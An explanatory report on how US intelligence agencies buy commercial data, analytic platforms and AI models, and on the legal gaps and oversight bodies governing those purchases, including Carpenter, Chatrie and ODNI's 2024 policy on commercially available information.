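# Oversight of AI Analytics and Commercial Data That Private Firms Supply to Intelligence Agencies

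## What do private firms supply to intelligence agencies, and who is meant to check it?

Intelligence agencies gather information about foreign governments, terrorist groups and spies so that political and military leaders can act on it. They intercept communications, recruit informants and fly satellites. Private companies also sell them records of people's movements and lives, software that searches and joins those records, and, increasingly, general-purpose AI models.

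Secrecy keeps the press, the ordinary courts and the public from watching intelligence agencies in the usual way, so democracies appoint others to do it. In the United States, the overseers are two committees of Congress, a special court, a dozen inspectors general, a privacy board, Congress's audit office and the agencies' own lawyers and privacy officers. Congress created most of these checks after the surveillance scandals of the 1970s and the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the typical worry was a government wiretap or a government file. An agency that buys data seldom needs outside permission, because the company has already gathered the data, often for advertisers, and sells it willingly.

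Under US law, the "intelligence community" consists of 18 agencies and offices. Two are independent: the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the rest. Nine belong to the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The other seven are parts of civilian departments. They include the intelligence side of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and two parts of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Office of Intelligence and Analysis and the intelligence arm of the Coast Guard.

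Some of the best public evidence comes from DHS agencies outside that list: Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service. They are law-enforcement bodies that are not bound by the intelligence community's rules on purchased data, but they buy similar products. The think tank Interface, in *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), describes an internal CBP document about a 2019–2021 pilot. In the document, CBP acknowledged acquiring personal data, including phone locations, both directly from a broker and through two commercial platforms. Such records are good evidence of how the products work and what mistakes buyers make with them, but poor evidence of how often the CIA or the NSA does the same.

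### Data, platforms and models

The simplest product that private firms supply is data. Data brokers gather personal records from many sources, from property deeds and loyalty cards to phone apps, and sell or license them. Intelligence officials call data that anyone can buy this way "commercially available information", or CAI. The best-known kind is phone location data. Apps pass a phone's position to advertising firms, sometimes during the automated auction that decides which advert appears, and brokers collect the locations. Analysts call the intelligence they draw from this data "advertising-based intelligence". In January 2021 DIA told Congress that it was funding another agency's purchases of location data aggregated from smartphones around the world. A panel of outside advisers repeated that disclosure in its report on CAI to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2022).

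A fusion platform joins records from many sources so that an analyst can search them together. DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis told the panel that it uses CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters product, to resolve identities, that is, to decide whether records in different databases concern the same person. The office said that checking a name against more records makes an analyst less likely to pursue the wrong person, which critics of the trade should take seriously. Other platforms bundle the tool with the sensitive data. Penlink's Tangles searches social media and the dark web, and its add-on Webloc lets the user analyse phone locations from the advertising trade.

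AI models are the newest of these goods. An analytic model ranks, links, classifies or summarises material for an analyst, and a general-purpose model can do all of that on request. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes with uses from logistics to military intelligence. Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the prototypes became the basis of tools that now run on the department's classified networks. His outlet, The Intercept, had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to see the contract papers, and many of the 400-odd pages were heavily redacted. In August 2026 a top NSA official said the agency wants access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). The NSA also has a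 key part in the government's voluntary programme for testing them.

ODNI's panel pointed out that agencies may use commercially available information (CAI) to build and train AI models. The data of everyone in the dataset then contributes to the tool, even though no analyst looks up any particular person.

### Whose computers hold the data

How much an overseer can see depends heavily on where the data is held. In agency-held use, which Interface calls "sovereign", the agency copies the purchased data onto its own systems and then controls who searches it, who receives it and when to delete it. In vendor-hosted use, which Interface calls "mediated", the data stays on the company's servers and the agency's analysts search it there through the company's software. In the most extreme form of vendor-hosted use, the agency never handles the data and instead buys a finished assessment in which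 a company's employees or algorithms have made the analytic judgements. ODNI's panel made much the same distinction in contractual terms, between ingesting a dataset directly and holding a licence with a continuing right of access.

Neither arrangement is safer in every respect. Some of the oversight practitioners whom Interface consulted thought that leaving data with the company lowers the risk that an agency will leak it or reuse it improperly. But the agency then has less control. It cannot easily mask the identities of bystanders in a database it does not run, and it has to trust the company to delete data when the law requires it. The company can also infer the agency's interests from its searches.

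Newer arrangements blur the line between government and company systems. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and the defence contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's cloud inside data centres accredited for classified intelligence work (Constantin, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, 2026). The data would have government-grade security, but a company would operate the machines. An agency may also hold all its records itself and still depend on a vendor for the model that analyses them.

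### The overseers and their reach

The Senate and House intelligence committees have the broadest remit. The executive branch must by law keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that it is planning. They can question officials, read classified files, cut off a programme's funding, and subpoena a company's records and executives. But they learn of a purchase only if the agency judges it significant or a member of Congress thinks to ask. A software licence is one line among thousands in a budget, so it can easily go unreported by the agency and unnoticed by members.

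The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, rules on government requests to wiretap, search or compel records for intelligence purposes. It can order a phone company to cooperate, and it checks how the government uses the authority it grants. When a company is willing to sell its data, the government does not need an order, so it does not apply to the court and the judges do not supervise the purchase.

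Inspectors general have the most useful powers over contractors. Twelve of these independent offices, which sit inside agencies and departments, cover the 18 intelligence elements. They audit programmes and investigate complaints, and can also open inquiries without a complaint. An inspector general in a department such as Defense or Homeland Security may open any inquiry he or she judges necessary, and has a right under the U.S. Code to all records "available to" the department that bear on its programmes. The inspector general can also subpoena documents and data "in any medium" from outside the government, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. A purchased dataset on the agency's own servers is clearly "available to" the department, but one that analysts can only query on a company's servers may not be. In that case, the inspector general needs either a contract clause that grants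 access or a subpoena.

Congress went further for the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who sits in ODNI and covers programmes under the Director of National Intelligence. The U.S. Code section *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* gives this official access to any employee of an intelligence element or its contractors. If a contractor's employee refuses to cooperate, the Director must take appropriate action, which may include ending the contract. The office can also subpoena records from private parties, but not on behalf of an intelligence agency, so an agency cannot use this power to obtain data for itself. The CIA's own inspector general has separate subpoena authority and must regularly report on its use, under the U.S. Code section *Inspector General for Agency*.

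The statute therefore covers a data broker that sells directly to an intelligence agency. Its coverage is less clear for a broker that sells to the agency's supplier, since that broker's staff are presumably not employees of a contractor in the statute's sense. A subpoena could still obtain the broker's records.

These powers have legal and practical limits. The Director of National Intelligence may stop an inquiry by the community's inspector general to protect "vital national security interests", but must send the intelligence committees the reasons within seven days. The inspector general's office issued no subpoenas of its own between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026). This is weak evidence of a limit, because companies often hand over documents when an investigator asks, and the office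 helped prosecutors and other agencies obtain eight grand jury subpoenas in the same period. A clearer limit, described in the same report, is that the office has no technical means of its own to reach most records outside ODNI. It often has to ask the agency under review to retrieve them, and it met substantive delays. Vendors' databases are unlikely to be easier to access than the government's own.

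Procurement law gives inspectors general another, limited way to obtain a company's records. When a supplier must certify its costs or prices, the government may examine its pricing and performance records to check the figures, and the U.S. Code allows an inspector general to subpoena those records. These powers are meant to catch overcharging, and buyers of ordinary commercial products generally do not require such certification.

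The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is an independent agency with five seats that reviews how the executive branch protects privacy while fighting terrorism. It chooses its own subjects within that remit. The U.S. Code entitles it to interview federal staff and to see the relevant records of any executive agency, including classified ones, but this access does not extend to covert action. The board cannot subpoena a company itself, so a majority of its members must ask the Attorney General to do it. The Attorney General then has 30 days to issue the subpoena or explain a refusal in writing, and must notify the judiciary committees after a refusal. The board needs three members for a quorum, which it has lacked since February 2025.

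The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, can begin a review on its own initiative, on the order of either chamber or at a committee's request. It may sue an agency that withholds records. It may subpoena a private company's records only if it already has a right to them by law or by the company's agreement, so its access can depend on the contract. The U.S. Code section *Availability of information and inspection of records* bars GAO from suing or issuing a subpoena for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, though GAO can still request them.

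Agency lawyers and privacy officers are the only people on this list who routinely see a purchase before the agency makes it. The U.S. Code section *Privacy and civil liberties officers* requires the Director of National Intelligence, the heads of the CIA, the NSA and the FBI, and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, among others, to appoint privacy and civil liberties officers. The agency's internal rules trigger the lawyers' and officers' reviews. They can influence a contractor only through the terms they persuade the agency to insist on, and they answer to the head of the agency that wants the product.

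### One purchase, from contract to report

Suppose an intelligence agency inside the Pentagon suspects a foreign shipyard of helping a government evade sanctions and wants to know who goes there. A company offers a platform that holds phone location data and includes a model that identifies devices that tend to travel together.

The company begins with a free trial, which the analysts use on a real shipyard. ODNI's panel counted free trials as commercially available information (CAI), so for privacy purposes the trial already amounts to a purchase. A lawyer or privacy officer at the agency may know about it if the agency's rules require a review this early, but no overseer outside the agency does.

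A contracting officer then signs a one-year licence. The lawyers and the privacy officer see the draft beforehand, which is the best time to demand copies of the search logs, a right of inspection or a deadline for deletion. The inspector general can read the contract as soon as it is signed, but nobody has to tell the office that it exists. The committees hear of it only if the agency considers it significant. An outsider might find a notice on SAM.gov, the government's public contracting site, where the panel found unclassified entries for the FBI, DIA and the Coast Guard. If a different agency does the buying, as with DIA's phone data, the entry will carry that agency's name. The intelligence agencies could not easily list such purchases either. The panel reported that earlier attempts to reconstruct them from procurement records had failed, and its first recommendation to the Office of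 the Director of National Intelligence was to catalogue them.

An analyst draws a box around a shipyard on a map and gets back about two hundred devices, one of which spends its nights at a house in Ohio. The analyst has found an American, so the agency's rules on information about US persons apply, and a compliance officer may learn of the search. If the agency holds the data, the search log is on its own systems, and an inspector general has a right to see it. If the vendor hosts the data, the company has the log, and the agency may or may not have a copy. Without a planned audit, an inspector general is most likely to hear of an improper search from somebody who saw it. That person could work for the company, because the U.S. Code procedure for reporting an "urgent concern" to an inspector general covers current and former contractors.

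The model ranks the Ohio phone's user as a probable associate of the yard's managers. No overseer learns of the ranking at this point, and the analyst may not know what produced it. The analyst's finished report says that, according to commercial data, an American is among the regular visitors. It goes to other agencies and perhaps to the intelligence committees, whose staff read the conclusion and a few words about its source. The staff could ask the agency for more, and the committee could summon the company. GAO could investigate the programme if a committee asked, but could not compel records once the President had designated the work as foreign intelligence. The PCLOB, even with all its seats filled, would have no jurisdiction because the case concerns sanctions evasion, though the same purchase would fall within its remit if the analysts were investigating terrorism.

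When the licence lapses a year later, an inspector general can check whether anyone deleted the agency's own copy of the data, if it kept one. If the data never left the company, the company still has all of it, along with a record of which shipyard the Pentagon was watching. To find out what happened to the data or the record, an inspector general has to ask the company, and can subpoena it if it refuses.

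## Why can an agency buy data that it would need a warrant to demand?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". In a criminal investigation the police normally need a warrant to search, and a judge may issue one only on probable cause to believe the search will turn up evidence. The amendment does not define a search. Until the 1960s courts mostly asked whether officers had trespassed on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a listening device on a phone booth, the Supreme Court held that the government also conducts a search when it intrudes on privacy that a person reasonably expects to have.

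Over the next dozen years the Court withheld that protection from many business records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) it held that a bank's customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had shown them to the bank and taken the risk that it would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended the reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. As long as the doctrine covered everything a company knew about its customers, agencies had no constitutional reason to buy records rather than demand them.

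### Carpenter and Chatrie

That changed for phone locations with *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Without a warrant, police investigating robberies at Radio Shack stores had ordered a wireless carrier to hand over seven days of records showing which cell sites a suspect's phone had connected to. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a five-justice majority, held that obtaining the records was a search. He declined to apply the third-party doctrine because location records reveal far more than bank slips do, since people carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political offices, and the police can look back at anybody's past movements. He also reasoned that people do not "share" their locations in the ordinary sense, because they can hardly live a modern life without a phone. Roberts called the decision narrow, and he did not rule on periods shorter than seven days or on techniques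 that involve foreign affairs or national security.

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) dealt with the shorter periods. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police got a warrant that required Google to search its Location History records for every phone within 150 metres. Google produced anonymous data on 19 phones, then fuller data on nine, then the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that the police had not needed a warrant, because two hours of locations reveal little and because Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History.

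Six of the nine justices disagreed. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that even two hours of records can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that officers who can choose any hours from an all-encompassing database have almost as much power when they choose only a few. Google's records were also more precise than those in *Carpenter*. They located a phone to within about 20 metres some 720 times a day, while the *Carpenter* records gave 101 less precise locations a day. As for whether users had chosen to share their locations, Google repeatedly prompted them to turn the feature on, and the prompt did not tell them how Google might give their movements to the government. The Supreme Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was adequate.

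None of the five opinions in the case mentions an agency that buys data. Kagan's wording gives both sides some support. She wrote in one place that police intrude on privacy when they "demand the information", and in others when they "acquire" or "access" it. She came closest to discussing a sale when she rejected the idea that people who use their phones normally share private information that can then be "freely passed on to the government". But she was writing about a company that had answered a warrant, so a later court could confine her words to that situation.

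Commentators disagree about how broad the *Chatrie* ruling is. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*, published in the week of the ruling, calls it a narrow rule about compelling companies to produce records. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, count it among the century's most important Fourth Amendment decisions. Justice Alito, who dissented, gave it the broadest reading, complaining that police must now get a warrant whenever they "access any cell-phone location information from a third party". His dissent is not binding, but lawyers who challenge purchases will quote it.

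### The argument that a sale compels nobody

The agencies settled on their position before *Chatrie*. In a memo of 15 January 2021 to the office of Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, DIA said it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence purposes, CyberScoop reported at the time. According to Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data* (2021), the agency reasoned that *Carpenter* concerned the records of particular people, while DIA obtains locations in bulk, and that the Court had expressly left national security out of its ruling.

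According to Wyden, DIA also told his staff that the Fourth Amendment covers only data that the government obtains by compulsion. He asked the Pentagon which of its other agencies shared that view. In replies that Wyden (2024) published, Ronald Moultrie, then the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence, neither adopted nor rejected the theory, but said that each agency must follow the amendment as courts understand it after *Carpenter*. In December 2023 he added that he knew of no law or ruling that requires a court order for information "equally available for purchase" to foreign adversaries, companies and private persons.

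In a letter to Wyden sent the same day, the NSA's director, General Paul Nakasone, confirmed that the agency buys "netflow" data, which records which internet addresses exchanged traffic but not what they sent. The purchases include records of traffic that begins and ends inside the United States. He wrote that the NSA does not buy the locations of phones known to be in the country. Nakasone listed the rules that the NSA follows but gave no legal theory of why a purchase needs no warrant. The letter is also in Wyden's packet. The agency may not need a new theory for netflow, because records of who contacted whom resemble the dialled numbers in *Smith*, and several appeals courts have held since *Carpenter* that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their internet addresses. Wyden objects that such records can show that somebody sought help from a suicide hotline or an abortion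 provider.

DIA's point about bulk is weaker after *Chatrie*. The police in that case also began with everyone in an area rather than a named suspect, and the majority was troubled by the power to pick anyone out of a database afterwards. The argument from compulsion has a different problem, because compulsion has never been the test for a search. Neither the listening device in *Katz* nor the thermal camera that officers pointed at a house in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) compelled anyone, yet the Court held that using each one was a search.

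The agencies have a stronger argument in the rule that the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. If a private person opens a parcel on his own initiative and gives the police what he finds, the police do not conduct a search by looking at it. A broker that gathered phone locations for advertisers before any agency asked is in a similar position. As Justice Gorsuch noted in *Chatrie*, the rule does not apply when the private party acts as the government's agent. A broker that adds a new source of data because an intelligence customer wants it comes closer to being an agent, though there is no clear test for when it becomes one.

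Moultrie's point about equal availability rests on another line of cases, which let the police look at what any member of the public could see, such as rubbish left at the kerb or a garden visible from an aircraft. It is doubtful that phone locations are public in that sense, because brokers mostly license data to businesses and an ordinary person cannot easily buy a stranger's movements. Some products are sold only to governments, so Moultrie's argument does not cover them. ODNI's panel excluded those products from its review and said that they raise separate legal questions.

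### The argument that the intrusion is the same

Critics argue that a phone's owner loses the same privacy whether her carrier is compelled to hand over her location data or a broker sells it. Wyden objects that agencies buy data they would need a court order to demand. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) argues that the outcome should matter, however agencies obtain the data, and that language models make the problem more serious by drawing inferences about many people at once.

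Selling device numbers instead of names offers little protection, though brokers often cite the practice in their defense. In 2019 the *New York Times* obtained 50 billion locations from the phones of 12 million Americans, and its reporters used public information to identify individuals within minutes. According to ODNI's panel, the reporters could follow President Trump through the phone of one of his Secret Service agents.

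The critics' best legal argument draws on *Stoner v. California* (1964), which held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room because the right belonged to the guest. By the same logic, a broker cannot waive a phone owner's rights by selling the data. An agency's lawyer would answer that the guest never agreed to let the clerk sell entry to strangers, whereas the phone's owner tapped "allow" and accepted terms that mentioned sharing with partners.

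The strength of that answer depends on what people agreed to. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, brought a case against the broker X-Mode Social, which had sold phone locations to military customers through contractors. The FTC argued that the company needed informed consent, and that users had to know about sales to "government contractors for national security purposes". Wyden wrote that in seven years of investigating the trade he had not found a company that gave such a warning. The FTC's case concerned the seller, so it did not make the agencies' purchases unlawful. But it weakens the claim that users consented, as does the majority's account in *Chatrie* of what Google failed to tell people.

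The critics now have the stronger argument about phone location data, although the agencies' position is still credible. The agencies have a better case for buying netflow data, because the Supreme Court has not overruled *Smith v. Maryland*.

No appeals court appears to have decided squarely whether buying such data is a search. In one of the closest cases, *United States v. Yang* (2020), postal inspectors traced Yang, a suspected mail thief, through a commercial database of number-plate sightings. The federal appeals court for the western states avoided the question by holding that he had no privacy interest in the movements of a rental car he had failed to return on time. One judge would have decided the question and found no search, because the database did not reveal the whole of Yang's movements. *Chatrie* has weakened that reason. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police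 Department* (2021), another appeals court held that police needed a warrant to use aerial tracking data that a private company had collected and willingly supplied. However, that company was working for the city, so the case differs from one in which a broker sells data it already holds.

Intelligence agencies' purchases are likely to produce few such cases. A court rules on a search when someone who knows about it challenges it, usually a defendant who wants to exclude evidence, and people seldom learn that an intelligence analyst has looked them up. An investigator can also use bought data as a lead and then get a warrant for the carrier's records, so the purchase never comes before the judge.

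Even if a court ruled that a purchase is a search, the agency might not need a warrant. The Supreme Court has required warrants for wiretaps aimed at domestic threats since 1972, but it has never decided whether spying on foreign powers and their agents requires one, and several lower courts have accepted an exception. The *Chatrie* majority explained the warrant rule in terms of searches for evidence of a crime. An agency could therefore concede that its purchase was a search but argue that it was reasonable without a warrant. That argument would be weakest for an American with no known foreign ties, whose data the agency holds only because it bought everyone's.

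### What the statutes leave out

Congress could have closed the gap that the courts left, and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 comes close. It forbids companies that offer communications or remote data storage to the public from giving customer records to a government body, unless an exception such as an emergency applies. The government must get a warrant, a court order or a subpoena, depending on how sensitive the records are. So a phone company cannot sell its customer list to the FBI.

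The same statute lets these companies give records, though not the contents of messages, to anyone "other than a governmental entity", including a broker. A broker generally offers no communications service to the public, so the statute does not stop it from selling the records to an agency. Other laws limit what phone carriers may do with customers' locations, but much of the data in the trade comes from apps rather than carriers' records. A weather app or a game that carries no messages may not count as a communications provider. Wyden describes the usual route as a chain from app developer to broker to defence contractor to agency. A company at the start of that chain may not know where its data ends up, and the statute punishes only knowing disclosure to the government.

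The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 mainly regulates "electronic surveillance", not intelligence gathering in general. The U.S. Code defines the term in four ways, all of which involve a surveillance device, such as a wiretap or a hidden microphone. An agency that downloads a file from a broker does not use one. Three of the four definitions also apply only where a person reasonably expects privacy and the police would need a warrant. *Chatrie* therefore widens the range of facts that could meet those three, but purchases still fall outside all four because they involve no surveillance device.

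FISA can apply to traffic records even though they contain no messages, because it defines the "contents" of a communication to include the identity of the parties and the fact that they communicated. If the NSA tapped a cable inside the country to collect the domestic traffic records that it now buys, it would need authority under FISA, but it avoids the Act by buying them.

FISA also lets the government demand business records. After 2001 the NSA used this power to collect the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, exposed the programme in 2013, and in 2015 Congress banned bulk collection under FISA's business-records orders. The ban limits what the government may compel, but Just Security points out that the same kind of bulk collection now takes place on a far larger scale through commercial purchases.

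### The rules that do apply

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, sets the general rules for intelligence agencies and governs their data purchases most directly. It lets an agency collect information about US persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved, and only if the information belongs to a listed category. One category is publicly available information. As ODNI's panel emphasised, the procedures of ODNI, the CIA and the Pentagon all define this to include whatever the public can get "by subscription or purchase". A bulk file of phone locations therefore counts as publicly available, just as a newspaper does.

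The label affects which sources analysts use. The order requires agencies to use the least intrusive feasible technique when they collect inside the United States or against Americans abroad, and the Pentagon's manual lists publicly available sources first among those to try. A rule meant to restrain collection can therefore lead an analyst to buy from a broker. The panel thought changes in the market had "considerably undermined" the reason for treating public information as harmless, but it was giving policy advice and did not attempt an independent legal analysis.

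The procedures require an agency to have an authorised mission. Under the Pentagon's manual, it must also consider the volume, proportion and sensitivity of the information it is likely to acquire on US persons. If those raise special concerns, the agency's head or a delegate must approve the collection and consider extra safeguards, such as tighter limits on searches, sharing and retention. The intelligence community's 2024 policy on CAI works within this scheme. All of these approvals come from inside the executive branch, and a president can change the order without Congress.

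Section 2.5 of the order covers any technique that would need a warrant in a criminal investigation, when an agency uses it in the United States or against an American abroad. The Attorney General must first find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. If the courts sided with the critics and looking up a phone's bought locations became such a technique, an agency would need that finding even where it did not need a judge's approval.

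The Privacy Act of 1974 gives citizens and permanent residents some rights over federal records about them, including the rights to see and correct those records, and requires agencies to publish notices of the record systems they keep. The Act covers a "system of records", meaning a group of records under an agency's control from which staff retrieve information by a person's name or another identifier assigned to that person. Files that analysts search in other ways, such as by drawing a box on a map, can fall outside the Act even when they are stored on the government's own servers.

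Whether the Privacy Act covers a vendor's database depends on whom the vendor runs it for. If an agency hires a company to operate a system of records on its behalf to carry out an agency function, the agency must apply the Act to that system. The White House budget office explained in 1975 that this requirement was not meant to cover private firms' own record-keeping. The Act therefore covers a watchlist that a contractor maintains for one agency, but usually not a database that the vendor also licenses to banks and insurers. In the second case, the Act applies only once the agency copies results into files that it searches by name. Even then, the CIA can exempt its systems from much of the Act, and other agencies can withhold classified records.

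### One phone, one week

Suppose DIA wants to know where the phone from the shipyard search, the one that is at a house in Ohio at night, went in a particular week.

If the government demands the week of location data from the phone's carrier for a criminal case, *Carpenter* and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act both apply. DIA would have to bring in the FBI or another agency with police powers. An agent would swear to the facts before a magistrate, who would decide whether they amount to probable cause. Visiting a shipyard is not a crime, so the magistrate might well deny the application. If the magistrate issued a warrant, the court would keep the papers, the carrier would keep a record of the demand, and a defendant could later challenge the search, as Carpenter and Chatrie did.

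In an intelligence case, the government would apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The Attorney General or a senior deputy would have to approve the application, and for surveillance of the phone itself, a judge would have to find probable cause to believe that its user was a foreign power or an agent of one. The phone's owner would probably never find out, but the court would have a file, and the Justice Department reports to the intelligence committees on how it uses these powers.

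Suppose DIA already has that week of locations in its smartphone data feed. According to the agency's 2021 account, which ODNI's panel reprinted, the vendor does not mark which locations are in the United States. DIA identifies those as the data arrives and keeps them in a separate database. To search it, an analyst needs approval from the agency's lawyers, compliance office and senior leadership. DIA had given that permission five times in two and a half years, which suggests restraint, at least at that agency at that time.

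Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's manual govern this search, and all three approvals come from within DIA. On the government's reading, neither *Carpenter* nor FISA applies. No judge sees a request, and the only records are the contract, the approval and whatever log the agency keeps. The week of data may be less complete than the carrier's, because apps report a phone's position only when their software runs. The analyst would search by the phone's advertising number, which identifies a device rather than a person, so the government could argue that the Privacy Act does not yet apply. The Act would apply once DIA opened a file under the owner's name, but the agency could still refuse to let her see the file if it were classified.

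## What do US intelligence agencies buy, and what rules do they set for themselves?

Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, gave a panel of outside advisers 90 days to describe how intelligence agencies used commercially available information (CAI) and to suggest rules for it. The panel delivered its classified report in January 2022. The public saw a redacted version in June 2023, after the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, filed a freedom-of-information request, according to EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023).

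### What the agencies knew in 2022

The panel found that the agencies were buying a great deal of CAI. According to EPIC's summary of the findings, the agencies did not know how much they were collecting, what types they were collecting, or what they were doing with it.

The panel advised the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to look for purchased data at several points, because agencies can also acquire data through arrangements equivalent to contracts, and the data then moves between systems. Officials would collect contracts and licences, and the agencies' chief information and data officers would audit the data flowing through their systems. Another suggested method is redacted in the released version.

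The panel wrote that CAI "clearly provides intelligence value", alone or combined with other information, and whether people or machines review it. The Intercept (2025) recalls an example from its earlier reporting on a sales presentation by a startup called Anomaly Six. The company bought phone locations that had leaked from apps, and used them to follow the Chinese navy through its sailors' phones and to follow CIA and NSA employees to and from work. Foreign spies can also buy this kind of data, which the panel listed as a counter-intelligence risk.

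The panel thought unfettered access to CAI could give the government powers that "may exceed our constitutional traditions or other societal expectations". But it also thought the agencies could not "willingly blind" themselves to information that everyone else could buy, so it did not propose a ban or a warrant rule. Besides the catalogue, it recommended common standards for purchases, on matters such as data quality, legal review, audits of use and regular re-evaluation.

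The panel also wanted more precise guidance on sensitive data. It argued that bulk data is almost always more sensitive than a small dataset, and that agencies should treat phone locations differently from newspapers. It wanted more senior officials to approve more sensitive purchases. It left the agencies to write the rules.

### Which data count as sensitive

ODNI issued a policy framework for commercially available information (CAI) in May 2024. Later that year it replaced the framework with a formal version, Intelligence Community Policy Memorandum 504 (01), *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*. ODNI made a technical amendment on 6 February 2025, according to the tracking page *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*. The change was probably small, because a later Space Force document that follows the amended policy defines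 sensitive CAI in the same words, except that it lists "sex" where the 2024 text has "gender identity".

The memorandum covers all commercially available information (CAI), including data that companies sell only to governments, which the panel had left out. An agency must have an authorised purpose, make reasonable efforts to find out where the data came from, check its quality and apply suitable safeguards. It may not use CAI to disadvantage people because of their race or religion, or to act against someone solely for exercising constitutional rights.

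The stricter rules apply only to "sensitive CAI". To qualify, a dataset must be something the agency paid for, or got free although the company would normally charge for it. The agency must also know or reasonably expect that it contains at least one of these:

- a "substantial volume" of personally identifiable information about US persons;
- more than a trivial ("de minimis") volume of data that can be traced to particular US persons and concerns their race, politics, religion, sexual orientation, health, genes, finances or something similarly harmful to disclose;
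- more than a trivial volume of data on the "sensitive activities" of US persons or of anyone in the United States. The definition covers activities that "over an extended period of time establish a pattern of life", point to a person's affiliations, help to predict what the person will do, or show that the person worshipped, protested or joined a group.

The exemptions cover published works, public records, and limited samples that an agency uses only to decide whether to buy the full dataset. The free trial in the shipyard example would not qualify as a sample, because the analysts used it on a real target.

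Data for research and development is also exempt if the agency notifies ODNI beforehand, a review board oversees the work and nobody uses the data for anything else. A team could therefore build an experimental AI model from bulk personal data without the approval that sensitive CAI normally needs. The memorandum does not specify whether using the model on real cases would count as another use of the data.

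ODNI acknowledges in the memorandum that drawing categorical lines around sensitive data is "challenging". It sets no numerical thresholds for "substantial", "de minimis" or "extended", so each agency has to interpret these terms. Two hypothetical purchases show how much discretion this gives agencies.

Suppose a company sells a worldwide contact file with the names, home addresses and phone numbers of 40 million people, 200,000 of them Americans. The file contains nothing about anyone's health, politics or movements, so only the "substantial volume" test matters. One agency's lawyer could conclude that the volume is not substantial because Americans make up only half of one per cent of the file, while another agency's lawyer could conclude that it is substantial because 200,000 people is the population of a fair-sized city. Both readings fit the text, because the memorandum does not specify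 whether to measure volume as a share or a count.

Suppose a company sells a month of precise locations for 5,000 phones around a port in Texas, and gives each phone a new random number every midnight. An official who wants the data could argue that nobody can follow a phone for more than a day, so the data establish no pattern of life over an extended period. A privacy officer would answer that a phone that leaves the same house every morning is easy to recognise under its new number, so an analyst could soon link its movements across the whole month.

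The definition's ambiguous grammar makes the disagreement worse. The words "over an extended period of time" may apply only to a pattern of life, or also to everything that follows in the list. If they apply only to a pattern of life, data showing a single afternoon at a union meeting could be sensitive. The Supreme Court's concern in *Chatrie* about short periods of tracking does not settle which reading is correct, because the justices were interpreting the Fourth Amendment, not an agency policy.

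If the agency decides that a dataset is not sensitive, it needs no special approval under the memorandum and does not have to include the purchase in its yearly report to ODNI. However, if it knows that another agency has classed the same or similar data as sensitive, it must explain its own decision. This check works only if the agency knows what the others have bought.

### Approvals, safeguards and reports

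Before an agency buys sensitive CAI, it must assess its need for the data, its legal authority, the privacy and security risks, the source and quality of the data, and whether techniques such as filtering or masking would meet the need with less exposure. It then decides whether the value "likely outweighs" the risks it cannot reasonably reduce. Lawyers and privacy officers take part "to the extent appropriate given operational security considerations". The head of the agency approves the purchase or delegates the decision in writing to a sufficiently senior official, and the agency needs no outside approval.

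In an emergency, an agency may buy first and complete these steps promptly afterwards. The 2024 memorandum requires the agency to document why it used this exception, so it is stricter than The Intercept suggested when it wrote that agencies can ignore the record-keeping rule entirely in an emergency. The greater weakness is that even in ordinary cases, agencies must keep records only as far as is "practicable" and consistent with protecting sources and methods.

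After approving a purchase, the agency considers whether the data needs "enhanced safeguards". If it does, the agency must adopt "one or more" measures, for which ODNI provides examples:

- limits on who can see or search the data;
- audits of searches;
- a written justification and senior approval before anyone searches for a known American;
- senior approval for data mining;
- masking of Americans' details until someone approves their release;
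- deletion of irrelevant information about Americans from search results;
- extra training.

An agency that chose only extra training would technically comply with this rule. The memorandum also requires systems that allow agencies to audit their privacy protections "as practicable", but it lets each agency decide whether analysts need permission to look up an American. DIA required that permission for its phone data in 2021, before the policy existed. Another agency with the same data could follow the policy without requiring permission.

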